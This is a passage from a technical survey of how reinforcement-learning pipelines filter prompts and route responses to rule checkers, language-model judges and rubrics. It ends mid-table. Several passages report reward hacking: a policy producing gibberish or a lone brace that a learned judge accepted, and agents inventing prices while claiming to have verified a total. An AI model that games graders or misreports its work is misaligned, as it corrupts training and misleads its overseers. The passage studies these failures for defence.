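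The condition on open-ended questions bans words such as "how" and "why", in English and Chinese. The ban works for one of the worked examples, which asks how a teacher in Valencia in 1937 used the natural environment in lessons. Applied literally, though, it would reject some checkable questions and miss some open-ended ones. "How many stations were there when the line opened?" has a numerical answer, and a question of this form appears among the samples of the project's own data, so the filter evidently did not enforce the ban strictly. Prompt C contains neither word, so the model has to reject it under the rest of the condition, because its answer would be an explanation.

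The worked examples include "2×8mm machine guns and 2×13.2mm machine guns" as an approved reference. The rules in *Vero* would probably remove a prompt whose answer has two values. Each decision is reasonable for a different grader, because a reference-based judge can compare two short lists of guns, while a string-matching program would reject a correct answer that listed them in a different order. A filter prompt should therefore describe the grader that will score the response, not just ask for "verifiable" questions.

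Sarch and colleagues filter questions and answers separately. A vision-language model with 235 billion parameters checks each question and its image for five problems: the image is irrelevant, the question is vague, the text is not in English, the image cannot establish a single answer, or the question requires more numerical precision than the image supports. Any one of these removes the question, with exceptions for some datasets.

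The precision flag catches a fault that is invisible in the text. One question asked for a category's share of a pie chart that had category names but no percentages. The reference answer was 20.76%. Nobody could read that number from the chart, so only a lucky guess would earn the reward, even though the prompt looks ideal for a rule-based verifier because its answer is a single number.

Another removed question asked which museum collection a painted portrait belongs to. The answer is specific enough for a program to match, but Sarch and colleagues removed the question because the image doesn't show the collection. They allow such questions only in the category meant to test outside knowledge. Here the flag measures whether the policy can find the answer, not whether a grader can check it. A builder who uses one flag for both will lose some checkable prompts that require outside knowledge.

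The second filter uses a language model to sort each reference answer into multiple choice, number, text or unresolvable. Rules then rewrite the first three types into a standard form, and the pipeline drops the rest. This filter also exposes some errors without anyone solving the problem. The removed references included a correlation of 1.215, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1, and a mass given in centimetres.

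SimpleQA used language models in a similar way, but people made the final decision. ChatGPT classifiers checked for missing units, answers that change over time and questions with more than one answer, and any flagged question went back to its writer for revision. That much human work is unrealistic for hundreds of thousands of prompts, and even an automatic filter takes at least one call to a large model per prompt.

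### A small trained classifier

Hayrapetyan and colleagues reduced that cost by training three small classifiers to make the same kinds of decision, one each for relevance to finance, missing context and verifiability. Each starts from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An added output layer converts those numbers into a probability for each of two classes. The only input is the question, cut off at 4,096 tokens.

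The verifiability classifier has to separate questions with compact, objectively checkable answers from open-ended analysis. Checkable questions include calculations, multiple-choice questions and any task whose final answer a small program can normalise and compare. A separate classifier handles missing context because a question can pass one and fail the other. For example, "What was the company's net margin in the year shown?" has a short numerical answer, but nobody can work it out without the accounts.

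A verifiability classifier's precision and recall measure how well it identifies checkable prompts, not how well a grader judges responses. Hayrapetyan and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.92. Accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall, are both 0.95. In a pool of 1,000 checkable questions and 1,000 others, a classifier with these rates would send 920 checkable questions to the verifier, miss 80, and wrongly send about 19 of the others. The reported figures are consistent with each other only if about half of the validation questions were checkable, and precision will be lower in a pool where such questions are rarer.

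The missing-context classifier flags questions that lack information. Its precision is also 0.98, but its recall is 0.90, so it misses one incomplete question in ten. These misses are more harmful than wrongly flagging complete questions, because the policy then trains on questions it can't answer.

These scores measure agreement with the labels, so it matters where the labels came from. Hayrapetyan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to label the training set for relevance and GPT-4.1-mini to label the one for missing context. They don't say who or what labelled the verifiability set, and they refer readers to the classifier's model card for the label definitions. If a language model made these labels too, the classifier may have learned that model's mistakes, and a validation set labelled by the same model would count them as correct. Anyone who reuses the classifier should label a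 few hundred of their own prompts by hand before relying on the 0.98.

A classifier that sees only the question can't detect a wrong reference answer. If the record for prompt A held 39.95 instead of 399.5, the classifier's score would be the same. The verifier would then reject every correct response, and if one response in the group made the same decimal error, GRPO would reinforce it. Hayrapetyan and colleagues state that their classifier judges whether a program could check an answer, not whether the stored answer is correct.

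The prompt alone also doesn't show what form the reference answer takes. The reference for "What did the rate rise do to the bond's price?" might be "−4.2%" or a paragraph. Fact-checking research has a similar limitation. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) point out that existing methods for finding checkable claims use only the text of the claim, and they propose adding context. For a router, the easiest context to add would be the reference answer, which the pipeline already has.

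A classifier may also rely on surface cues that separate the two classes in its training data. In finance data, checkable questions are often full of numbers, while open-ended ones tend to ask "why" or "how". The classifier may therefore give a high score to "How would a 2% rate rise affect a firm with $40 million of debt?", which asks for an analysis, and a low score to "Why did the auditors reject the accounts: fraud, error or missing records?", which is a multiple-choice question. The verifiability classifier reached its best validation score after only 200 training steps, compared with 1,600 for the relevance classifier. This suggests that it relied largely on simple cues, but the evidence is weak because the training sets differed.

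Other tests can have their own small classifiers. *DeepPavlov Strikes Back* (Nikolaev, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit with a classifier for "evergreen" questions, whose answers don't change. The classifier is meant to let a system skip needless web searches, but it would also help a router find questions with stable answers.

### Trial solutions

A wrong reference answer usually goes unnoticed until a person or model tries to solve the problem. Rastogi and colleagues needed such a check because they had found wrong and inconsistent answer keys in the question banks of PhysicsWallah, the Indian education company where they work. They started with 1.78 million questions and first removed those with images, which a text model can't see, and those with mathematical notation that would not compile. A language model then removed questions without enough information to solve, and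 another filter removed questions on subjects outside the exams, leaving 1.36 million.

To test the answer keys, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote one solution to each question, and a smaller model judged whether the final answer matched the key. About 80% of the questions passed this way. The rest got four new solutions each and passed if any of them matched, which added another 8%. Those still unresolved got sixteen more, again needing only one match, which added 4%. About 1.25 million questions passed in total.

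Accepting any match keeps difficult questions that the solver gets right only occasionally, but it also gives wrong keys many chances to pass. Let p be the probability that one solution matches a wrong key, through a shared mistake, a guess or an error by the judge. If solutions are independent, the probability of at least one match in n attempts is:

P(accept) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A question that goes through all three stages gets 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 attempts. The table shows how often a question with a wrong key would pass.

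| Probability that one solution matches the wrong key | After 1 solution | After 5 solutions | After all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 66% |
| 25% (a blind guess among four options) | 25% | 76% | 99.8% |

A strong model rarely guesses blindly, so the bottom row is an extreme case. But the wrong options in exam questions often correspond to common mistakes, so solutions may choose the same wrong option more than 1% of the time. Numerical questions are safer because two unrelated errors seldom produce the same number. Rastogi and colleagues' data contains both kinds, along with true/false questions. The rule also accepts ambiguous questions. If a question has two defensible answers, some solution will probably match the answer key, and in training the verifier will reject responses that give the other answer.

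The rule also makes the opposite error. Some of the 8% of questions that never matched must have had correct keys but been too hard for the solver. The test can't separate these from questions with wrong keys.

Wrong answer keys that go undetected are likely to be concentrated among the questions that look hardest. Rastogi and colleagues had the model they were about to train answer each question four times, and they saved the questions it never got right for the last phase of training. A question with a wrong key would usually be in that group. Qu and colleagues use a stricter rule. Before each stage of training, they sample eight responses to each question and keep the question only if between one and seven are correct. They treat a question with no correct responses as impossible or too noisy, accepting that they will lose some hard questions with correct keys.

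Checking a reference answer against a model's own answers is stricter when the model gets fewer attempts. For part of their supervised fine-tuning data, Hayrapetyan and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 answer 40,000 synthetic questions once each, without seeing the reference answers. A GPT-5.5 judge kept the 32,000 questions where the two answers agreed. Allowing only one attempt makes a match with a wrong reference less likely, but it also discards every question that Kimi K2.6 answered incorrectly.

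Pipelines that already generate 21 solutions could use them better by comparing them with one another. If 19 of them agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is suspect. If they give many different answers, the question is probably hard or ill-posed. Agreement between solutions from a single model is limited evidence, because they can all contain the same mistake. A person should therefore review a sample of the disputed keys.

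### Whether filtering improves training

Hayrapetyan and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on their selected questions, using GRPO with rule-based rewards. They gave the models no finance training beforehand and sampled eight responses per question. Accuracy on 778 questions from FINESSE-Bench, a benchmark of finance exams and trading problems, rose from 56.0% to 59.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 61.0% to 64.0% for the 4-billion-parameter one, a gain of about 23 questions each.

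The result shows that a policy can learn from the questions the classifier selected, but not how much the classifier contributed, because there was no run on unfiltered questions. The same gain might have come from GRPO on any finance questions with short answers, or from practice in reasoning before answering. A controlled test would train the same model with the same verifier on the same number of questions drawn at random from the same pool.

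Sarch and colleagues made this kind of comparison for images and text. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with and without each filter and measured its average score on the benchmarks in each category.

| Task category | No filter | Question filter | Answer filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and text in images | 60.0 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Science and mathematics | 45.4 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
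| Spatial reasoning and actions | 56.3 | 58.2 | not applied |
| Knowledge and recognition | 62.5 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| Locating and counting objects | 54.7 | 54.1 | not applied |

The question filter raised results by 1.9 points in spatial reasoning and lowered them by 1.8 in science and mathematics. The answer filter added 2.1 points in knowledge and recognition and made almost no difference in the other two categories where Sarch and colleagues used it. They kept both filters because the largest gains outweighed the small losses. That reasoning is fair for the answer filter but generous for the question filter, whose average effect across the five categories is close to zero. The question filter may have lowered results in science and mathematics by removing difficult questions with good references, since the model that judges a question may mistake difficulty for ambiguity.

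Choosing whole datasets had a clearer effect. Sarch and colleagues screened more than 250 datasets by size, image resolution and answer format, then read about 50 examples from each of the roughly 100 remaining. They looked for an annotation error rate below 5%, a single answer to each question, and a format their graders could handle, and kept 59 datasets. Training on their selection raised science and mathematics scores by 4.6 points, while a random sample from all the candidates lowered them by 0.2. On charts, their selection raised scores by 3.4 points and the random sample by 2.5. The selection also improved quality in ways unrelated to checkability, so checkability can't be credited with the whole gain. The result still suggests that a builder should read about 5,000 examples before using a large model to judge every prompt.

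### Rewriting a prompt or dropping it

Developers can sometimes rewrite a prompt that fails a test so that the verifier can still check it. The simplest rewrite narrows the question. SimpleQA, for example, replaced "when" with "what year" or "what date". This works if the original question had a definite answer but didn't specify its form.

Other rewrites change the form of the answer. Sarch and colleagues turned long answers about charts into a single checkable query, reduced geometry problems to one multiple-choice letter, and asked the model to click on an object instead of drawing a box around it. Each change makes the response easier to score, but a multiple-choice letter is also easier to guess. Su and colleagues instead removed the options from exam questions, which made guessing harder.

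A developer can also add a checkable part to an open-ended prompt. Sarch and colleagues took prompts about images and added one to ten constraints that a program can check, making sure the constraints didn't conflict. A language model then reworded the result to sound natural. The same method would turn prompt D into a request for a condolence letter of under 150 words in two paragraphs. The verifier could count the words and paragraphs, but a second grader would have to score the rest.

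Rewriting a prompt so that it can be checked can change the skill it trains. Prompt C, "What caused the 2008 financial crisis?", could become "In which month of 2008 did Lehman Brothers file for bankruptcy?", which passes all six tests. Qu and colleagues generate many of their questions this way, by having a language model extract facts from web pages and write a question for each. But the new question tests recall of a date, whereas the original required the policy to weigh several causes and explain how they were connected. A pipeline that rewrites every such prompt will have reliable rewards but won't train the policy to explain.

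Hayrapetyan and colleagues argue that a precise reward on a narrower set of tasks is better than a noisy one that treats similar style as correctness. This is a good reason to keep C away from string matching, but not to drop it from training. Sarch and colleagues remove answers that need semantic comparison, but they exempt captioning and instruction following and use a language-model judge for most of those prompts.

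*Soft-SVeRL*, by Dash, Clavier and colleagues, offers another option for partly checkable prompts like B. It converts each prompt into a checklist of separate requirements, which a rubric judge then scores. For B, one item could cover the number of bullets and another the article's main finding, and the prompt would keep its original wording.

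## Assigning graders to prompts and responses

After a pipeline identifies which prompts a program can check, its router must still assign a grader to each response. Routers differ mainly in how finely they make these assignments. The coarsest assign one grader to a whole dataset. Finer ones select a grader using a record stored with each prompt, or after a rule has checked the response. Some pipelines instead apply several graders to the same response and combine the scores.

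### By dataset or task label

The simplest router is a lookup table that lists a grader for each dataset or task. Developers were using small versions by 2024. When a question had a fixed answer, the policy had to write it in a set format so that a rule could check it. Code had to pass test cases. When the reference answer was free-form, a reward model checked whether the response matched it. The same model scored creative writing, which had no reference answer, from the prompt and response alone. By 2025 such a table could cover more than 20 tasks with three kinds of grader: rules, a language model with a reference answer, and a preference reward model without one. Olmo 3 uses separate verifiers for mathematics, code and instruction following, and a language-model judge for chat.

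*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes how Tencent's Yuanbao team assigns graders when training the search agent in its assistant. The team uses exact matching for problems with one fixed answer. For mathematics, logic and science problems whose answers can take several forms, it trained models to predict whether an answer means the same as the reference. It scores search responses with a preference reward model and runs programs against test cases in an isolated environment.

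In the second stage of training, the label on a mathematics, coding, logic or science prompt selects one of four expert models, each trained beforehand on its own subject. A token in the response gets a positive advantage if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the policy does, and a negative one if the expert assigns it a lower probability. The pipeline therefore doesn't have to grade these responses in this stage, though search responses still earn rewards.

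A lookup table takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can inspect it. A wrong entry affects a whole dataset, so reading a few dozen examples will usually expose it. But datasets are rarely uniform. Su and colleagues found that many exam problems have no single numerical answer, and a table that sends everything labelled "mathematics" to answer matching would misroute them. The Yuanbao team has a second grader for such problems, but its account of the rewards doesn't explain how the pipeline identifies them, which can't be done from the subject label alone.

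Chat logs have the opposite problem. A user may well ask prompt A, "What is 17% of 2,350?", in the middle of a conversation. The label "chat" would send it to a preference reward model when it should go to the verifier.

### By metadata on each sample

A router can avoid both problems if each prompt has its own metadata. *AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, uses this design to train agents to complete tasks in simulated consumer, business and office software. Its pipeline generates each task together with the means of checking it, so the router can use the task's metadata to send the agent's work to rules, a rubric judge or both. The rules check the structure of the output and compare it with a reference, exactly or approximately. Some rubrics apply to every task, and others cover the procedures of one kind of task.

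Under this design, the record for A would name a rule and the answer 399.5. The record for B, the summary in exactly three bullet points, would name a rule for the count and a rubric for the content. The record for C, on the causes of the 2008 crisis, would name only a rubric. A developer who starts from existing datasets has to create these fields, and can do so with the filters and classifiers from the previous section. For example, the answer types that Sarch and colleagues assign are nearly enough to choose a grader.

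Reading a field takes almost no compute during training, and a developer can check why any response got the grader it did. But this approach requires thousands of records instead of a few dozen table entries. A single wrong field does little damage, so it is hard to notice, but it causes every response to that prompt to be misgraded on every pass through the data.

AgentOmnia uses a language-model judge to score a response when a rule check fails to run. This would help with parsing failures like those in Xin's audit, but not when a rule runs normally and rejects a correct answer.

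The team converts both rule-based and rubric-based rewards to 0 or 1, which puts them on one scale but discards some of the rubric's information. If the cutoff were 0.5, responses with rubric scores of 0.7 and 1.0 would both get 1, and GRPO would not favor the better one. The team's description of the router also doesn't cover how the pipeline combines the two rewards when a task uses both. For prompt B, three empty bullets would earn 0 if a response had to pass both checks, but 0.5 if the pipeline averaged the two rewards.

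Even correct metadata may cover too little. When the team audited suspicious high-reward attempts, it found an agent that had chosen the best set of suppliers without comparing all the options or proving that its choice was optimal. A rule that compares the final plan with the reference would give this attempt full marks. In another task, the agent invented prices for groceries that weren't listed and claimed to have verified the total. The metadata can prevent such rewards only if the developer anticipated the problem and wrote a criterion for it.

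AgentOmnia's model improved from 9.16% to 37.11% on a difficult set of agent tasks. That gain also reflects supervised fine-tuning and a new training curriculum, so it doesn't isolate the router's effect.

### By the outcome of a rule check

A router can also choose the grader after the model responds. Since an answer-matching rule's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections, a pipeline can keep the acceptances and send everything else to a judge. Another Huawei report, *SearchArt* (2026), does this for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The rules test for an exact match, equal numbers, equal sets or some task-specific condition. A response that passes gets 1, and any other is marked "inconclusive" instead of 0. A judge then compares the inconclusive answers with the reference and scores them between 0 and 1. The judge is meant to handle paraphrases, alternative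 names for people and places, and differences in language or format.

This triggers the judge far more often than AgentOmnia's safeguard does. A simple rule for prompt A might read the first number in the marked box and compare it with 399.5.

| Answer in the box | What the rule does | Judge called only if the rule fails to run | Judge called whenever the rule doesn't accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399.5 | Finds a match | 1 | 1 |
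| 399 and a half | Reads 399, finds no match | 0, a false negative | Judge decides |
| 400 | Finds no match | 0, correctly | Judge decides, and may accept it |
| Three hundred and ninety-nine and a half | Finds no number and stops with an error | Judge decides | Judge decides |

The right-hand column corrects the grade of the second answer but sends the third to a grader that might accept 400 as close enough. A rule with three verdicts would avoid some of these errors. It could return a final 0 when the response and the reference are both plain numbers and differ, and send only the unclear cases to the judge. It would still make mistakes, such as rejecting 0.17 when the reference is 17 and the question is about a percentage.

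#### What a fallback gains

Experiments in mathematics support this design, with some reservations. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that is given the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". They trained it on 159,000 examples, half for each label. During reinforcement learning, the pipeline calls TinyV only when the rule has rejected a response. The table compares policies trained with the rule alone and with TinyV added.

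| Benchmark (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B, rule only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, with a 6% training overhead. Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues selected because rules tend to misjudge their answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The 5,000 training questions were also ones where the rule had already marked correct answers wrong. A fallback should help less on ordinary questions with short numerical answers, where the rule makes fewer mistakes.

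Some of the benefit comes from the policy learning from more prompts. Early in training, the rule marked no response correct for about half the prompts, so the policy learned nothing from them. Larger language models marked none correct for only 35%.

Instead of using a fallback, one can train only on questions that a rule can check easily. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions from another dataset, and the policies did worse on HardVerify-Math, at 53.0% and 55.8%. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to drop every prompt that is hard to check with a rule.

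Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement with a general-purpose reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters as the fallback. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. On general-science questions, where the rule does worst, the gain was 3.6 points. This judge added 25.7% to training time, about four times the overhead of TinyV, which is the same size. It is probably slower because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Xu and colleagues built a version of TinyV that reasons first but rejected it as too slow.

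The overhead of a fallback also depends on the policy. When the policy is usually wrong, most of its responses go to the judge, so the overhead should fall as the policy improves.

#### What a fallback costs in false positives

When a rule is the only grader, a wrong answer almost always gets 0. With a fallback, every wrong answer gets a second chance. Let p be the share of responses that are correct, a the share of correct responses that the rule rejects, b the share of those that the judge then accepts, and f the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts. Assuming the rule never accepts a wrong response, the fallback removes more errors than it adds if:

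p · a · b > (1 − p) · f

At the error rates Gupta and Joshi report in the MATH-500 comparison, the fallback reduces errors only if the policy is right more than about 79% of the time. If the judge accepted only 2% of wrong responses, the threshold would fall to about 19%. Real thresholds are probably somewhat higher, because the answers that a rule wrongly rejects have unusual forms and may confuse the judge too. The threshold matters because developers often choose training questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

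Huang and colleagues tested their judge on responses that the rule had not accepted, which is the right test for a fallback. On their main training dataset, the judge had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50. Random guessing had a precision of 0.07, which implies that roughly 7% of these responses were correct. Out of 1,000 such responses, the judge would therefore accept about 35 of the 70 correct ones and about 15 of the 930 wrong ones. This false-positive rate is below 2%, which is low enough for the fallback to help.

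This rate can change once a policy trains against the judge. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model as a verifier, and its precision and recall both improved on fixed responses. In training, however, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish, and the judge accepted these answers. A rule would have given them 0, but the fallback design passed them on to the judge. The best checkpoint scored 55.6%, only slightly above the 55.0% from the rule alone. On another mathematics dataset, average accuracy dropped from 58.7% to 55.5%.

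Accuracy didn't collapse when Huang and colleagues repeated the training with xVerify, a judge that writes no reasoning and had best resisted their attacks on fixed judges. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. This is one run with one such model, but it gives a reason besides speed to prefer short verdicts from a fallback judge.

SearchArt uses a separate system to audit the judge's decisions against written criteria and examples of known exploits, and the team adds new exploits after each experiment. An updated version replaces the old one only if it catches at least 95% of the known cases, wrongly flags fewer than 5% of normal responses, and meets two limits on overall accuracy. The audit can only find exploits after a policy has begun to use them, so someone has to run it often enough to stop a bad training run.

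#### Two graders within one group

Choosing the grader separately for each response, unlike routing by labels or metadata, can mix graders within one GRPO group, as when a fallback scores some responses with a rule and others with a judge. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a question. Two match the reference exactly and get 1 from the rule. A third is a correct paraphrase, which an unsure judge scores at 0.6, and the fourth is wrong and gets 0. The mean is 0.65, so the paraphrase has a normalized advantage of about −0.12. The update makes a correct response slightly less likely because a different grader scored it.

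The problem disappears if the judge gives only 0 or 1, as TinyV does. The rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and all three correct responses get +0.58. SearchArt allows any judge score between 0 and 1, so its policy may learn to prefer the reference's wording. That might be harmless for names and dates, but in a longer answer it would reward imitating one writer's style.

### Several graders for one response

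A router that can choose only one grader works badly for prompts like B. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead prepare several graders for each prompt before training starts. Their method needs no reference answers, human comparisons or specially trained reward model.

A small classifier gives each prompt a task label, and GPT-5 then writes a rubric with weighted criteria. The label affects the rubric but does not determine the grader. Another language model extracts any constraints that code can check and turns them into short Python programs. The constraints must belong to a fixed list of types, such as word counts, required or forbidden words, opening text and list format, so that a hostile prompt cannot produce arbitrary code. The pipeline runs each program once on a test input. If the program fails, the pipeline asks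 for a new version up to three times, and discards the program if it still fails.

During training, every response gets up to three scores between 0 and 1:

- the rubric score, s_r, is the weighted average of a judge's verdicts, where "yes" counts as 1, "part" as 0.5 and "no" as 0;
- the global score, s_g, is a judge's overall mark out of ten, divided by ten;
- the code score, s_c, is the share of the programs that the response passes.

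If the prompt has at least one working program, the reward is:

R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

Otherwise the code score drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. The weight α starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 800 training steps. Weng and colleagues reason that responses to one prompt become similar in overall quality as training goes on, so the global score distinguishes them less well.

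Suppose B's rubric has three criteria: the summary states the article's main finding (weight 5), gives the evidence for it (weight 3) and keeps the article's main caveat (weight 2). B's one program counts the bullets. The scores below are illustrative.

| Response | Rubric | Global | Code | Reward without code, α = 1 | Full reward, α = 1 | Full reward, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound bullets, evidence only partly given | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
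| Five excellent bullets | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Three empty bullets | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Without the code score, the response with five bullets ranks first although it ignores the instruction. With all three scores, the response that does what the user asked ranks first. In the last column, at the end of training, three empty bullets earn as much as five excellent ones because the code score makes up half of the reward. This could matter only if no response in the group has both the right number of bullets and good content. A pipeline could ignore the code score unless the rubric score reaches some minimum. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed formula doesn't resolve severe disagreement between the scores.

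A builder would also need to confirm that the extraction step catches instructions like B's. Weng and colleagues extracted 8,887 constraints from about 5,000 instruction-following prompts. Required words made up 31% of the constraints and paragraph counts 22%, but the breakdown has no category for the number of bullets. If the extraction missed B's constraint, the router would treat B as an ordinary writing prompt. At scoring time, if a checking program keeps crashing on a response, the pipeline counts the constraint as failed, so a software fault can cause a good response to rank below the others.

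#### Evidence for the combined reward

Weng and colleagues tested the code score on 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each, scoring every group ten times with and without it. The top-ranked response met all the checkable constraints 48.0% of the time without the code score and 69.5% with it. Some improvement was inevitable because the test used the same programs as the reward. A second measure, more independent of those programs, is how often a response's advantage changes sign between scorings because the judges are inconsistent. The code score reduced this from 18.6% to 11.8%.

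They also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with several versions of the reward, keeping the prompts and other settings the same. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, and WritingBench tests how well it writes.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Preference reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
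| Rubric score | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global scores | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global and code scores | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The off-the-shelf preference reward model improved writing almost as much as the full combination but made the policy slightly worse at following checkable instructions, so it suits prompt D, the condolence letter, better than B. Adding code raised IFEval by 3.5 points but WritingBench by only 0.9. The larger gain on IFEval is expected, because the code rewards the same kind of behaviour that IFEval tests. The preference reward model may therefore be enough for a set of prompts like D, and it needs no rubrics.

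The combination takes a lot of compute. With rule-based rewards alone, a training step took 313 seconds. Adding the judges raised that to 563 seconds, or 449 when the pipeline scored some responses while it was still generating others. A faster judge model brought it down to 337 seconds, 7.7% above the rule-based baseline. These times don't account for the 16 GPUs the judges occupied, as many as the training itself. Rubrics need to be written only once, and every response to a prompt can reuse them.

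Large developers also appear to be moving towards such mixtures. Weng and colleagues cite the reports on Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash as signs that rubrics, language-model judges and programs are practical rewards in large-scale post-training.

#### When the rubric is worse than none

A design that writes a rubric for every prompt will produce some bad ones. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured the effect of rubric quality on 300 comparisons in which the worse response had the more attractive style. A judge based on Qwen3-8B picked the better response 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good rubric and 49.3% with a poor one. With a different base model, poor rubrics lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 39.6%. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the two responses, so the good ones were bound to help to some extent. Still, the drop below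 the no-rubric baseline is a serious problem for a pipeline that applies every rubric it generates.

Their remedy is another kind of fallback. They trained the judge to label each rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before using it, and the system scores the responses without the rubric if the label is "misleading". Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for the same base model trained to judge without rubrics. The judge compares two responses at a time, so a GRPO pipeline that scores each response separately would have to adapt the method. It would also have to decide once per prompt whether to use the rubric, because scores within a group would not be comparable if some responses were scored with the rubric and others without it.

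### Combining the designs

A pipeline can combine these designs, and the evidence favours adding the finer ones only where the coarser ones fail. A lookup table is enough for a uniform dataset, but a dataset that mixes numerical answers with explanations needs metadata. A fallback is worth adding when many of the answers the rule rejects are correct and the judge accepts few wrong ones. A builder can check this before training by measuring both rates on a sample of the rule's rejections and putting the results into the inequality above.

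A pipeline that uses more than one grader should store the grader's name with every reward. If the fallback judge's share of positive rewards suddenly rises, the policy may have found a response that the judge wrongly rewards. The average reward alone would make this look like progress.

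## Testing a router and setting its threshold

A router can mistakenly send an open-ended prompt to the rule-based verifier or a checkable prompt to the reward model. A builder can count both kinds of mistake by labelling a sample of prompts by hand and comparing the labels with the router's choices.

| | Router sends the prompt to the verifier | Router keeps the prompt from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
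| Checkable prompt | Right choice. The verifier still rejects some correct answers because of their form | Wrongly kept from the verifier. A learned grader scores an answer that a program could have settled, or the pipeline drops the prompt |
| Open-ended prompt | Wrongly routed to the verifier. The reward has little to do with quality | Right choice. The learned grader still has its biases |

If the router wrongly keeps prompt A, the 17% sum, from the verifier, the harm depends on what happens to the prompt instead. A reference-based judge that has the answer 399.5 will seldom misgrade a response, so the main drawback is the extra model call. A preference reward model has no reference and may favour a well-presented wrong answer. If the pipeline drops the prompt, it loses one training example, which matters little when checkable prompts are plentiful.

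Wrongly routing an open-ended prompt to the verifier usually does more harm than the opposite mistake. Prompt D, the condolence letter, has no reference answer for the verifier to compare against, so the mistake should show up in the logs. Prompt C, on the 2008 crisis, has a reference answer, so string matching will usually reject every response and waste the whole group, or reinforce a response that matches by accident.

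Prompt B, the summary in exactly three bullet points, belongs in both rows because it is suitable for the bullet counter but unsuitable for answer matching. A pipeline with several graders therefore needs a separate table for each one.

### How the share of checkable prompts changes precision

Hayrapetyan and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.92 for their verifiability classifier. On a balanced set, these figures imply that it passes about 1.9% of open-ended prompts as checkable. The table applies that rate and the same recall to pools of 10,000 prompts with different checkable shares.

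| Checkable share of the pool | Checkable prompts sent to the verifier | Open-ended prompts sent to the verifier | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,600 | 94 | 98% |
| 30% | 2,760 | 131 | 95% |
| 10% | 920 | 169 | 84% |
| 5% | 460 | 178 | 72% |

Precision in any pool can be calculated from the odds. A precision of 0.98 on a balanced set means that the classifier passes 49 checkable prompts for every open-ended one. In a pool where 10% of prompts are checkable, the odds before classification are 1 to 9, so the odds among the passed prompts are 49 to 9, which is a precision of about 84%. A reported 0.98 could be rounded from anything between 0.975 and 0.985, which gives a precision between 81% and 88% in this pool.

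The more common mistake also differs between the two pools. In the balanced pool, the router wrongly withholds 400 prompts from the verifier and wrongly sends it 94. In the 10% pool, those counts are 80 and 169.

General chat data probably resembles the lower rows. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sorted 34,887 short English queries from a public collection of conversations, and 25% were closed-ended. That category includes well-scoped writing tasks as well as questions with one right answer, so the checkable share must be lower. Checkable categories made up 8.0% of Ouyang and colleagues' user prompts, and at that share precision would be about 81%.

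These figures assume the classifier still passes 1.9% of open-ended prompts when they come from a different source, which a builder should check. Labelling 300 of the prompts it passes is enough to estimate precision to within about four percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate. In the 10% pool, only 80 of the 8,911 rejected prompts are checkable, so a random sample of 300 rejections would contain about three. A builder can estimate recall more efficiently by sampling heavily from prompts that score just below the threshold, then weighting the counts to match the pool.

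### Choosing the threshold

The classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the router sends the prompt to the verifier if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold sends fewer open-ended prompts to the verifier but also fewer checkable ones. The table illustrates this trade-off for 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of them checkable. Its figures are based on the assumption that the scores of checkable and open-ended prompts follow bell curves of equal width, positioned to reproduce the finance classifier's reported rates.

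| Threshold | Checkable prompts sent (of 1,000) | Open-ended prompts sent (of 9,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 967 | 450 | 68% |
| As reported | 920 | 169 | 84% |
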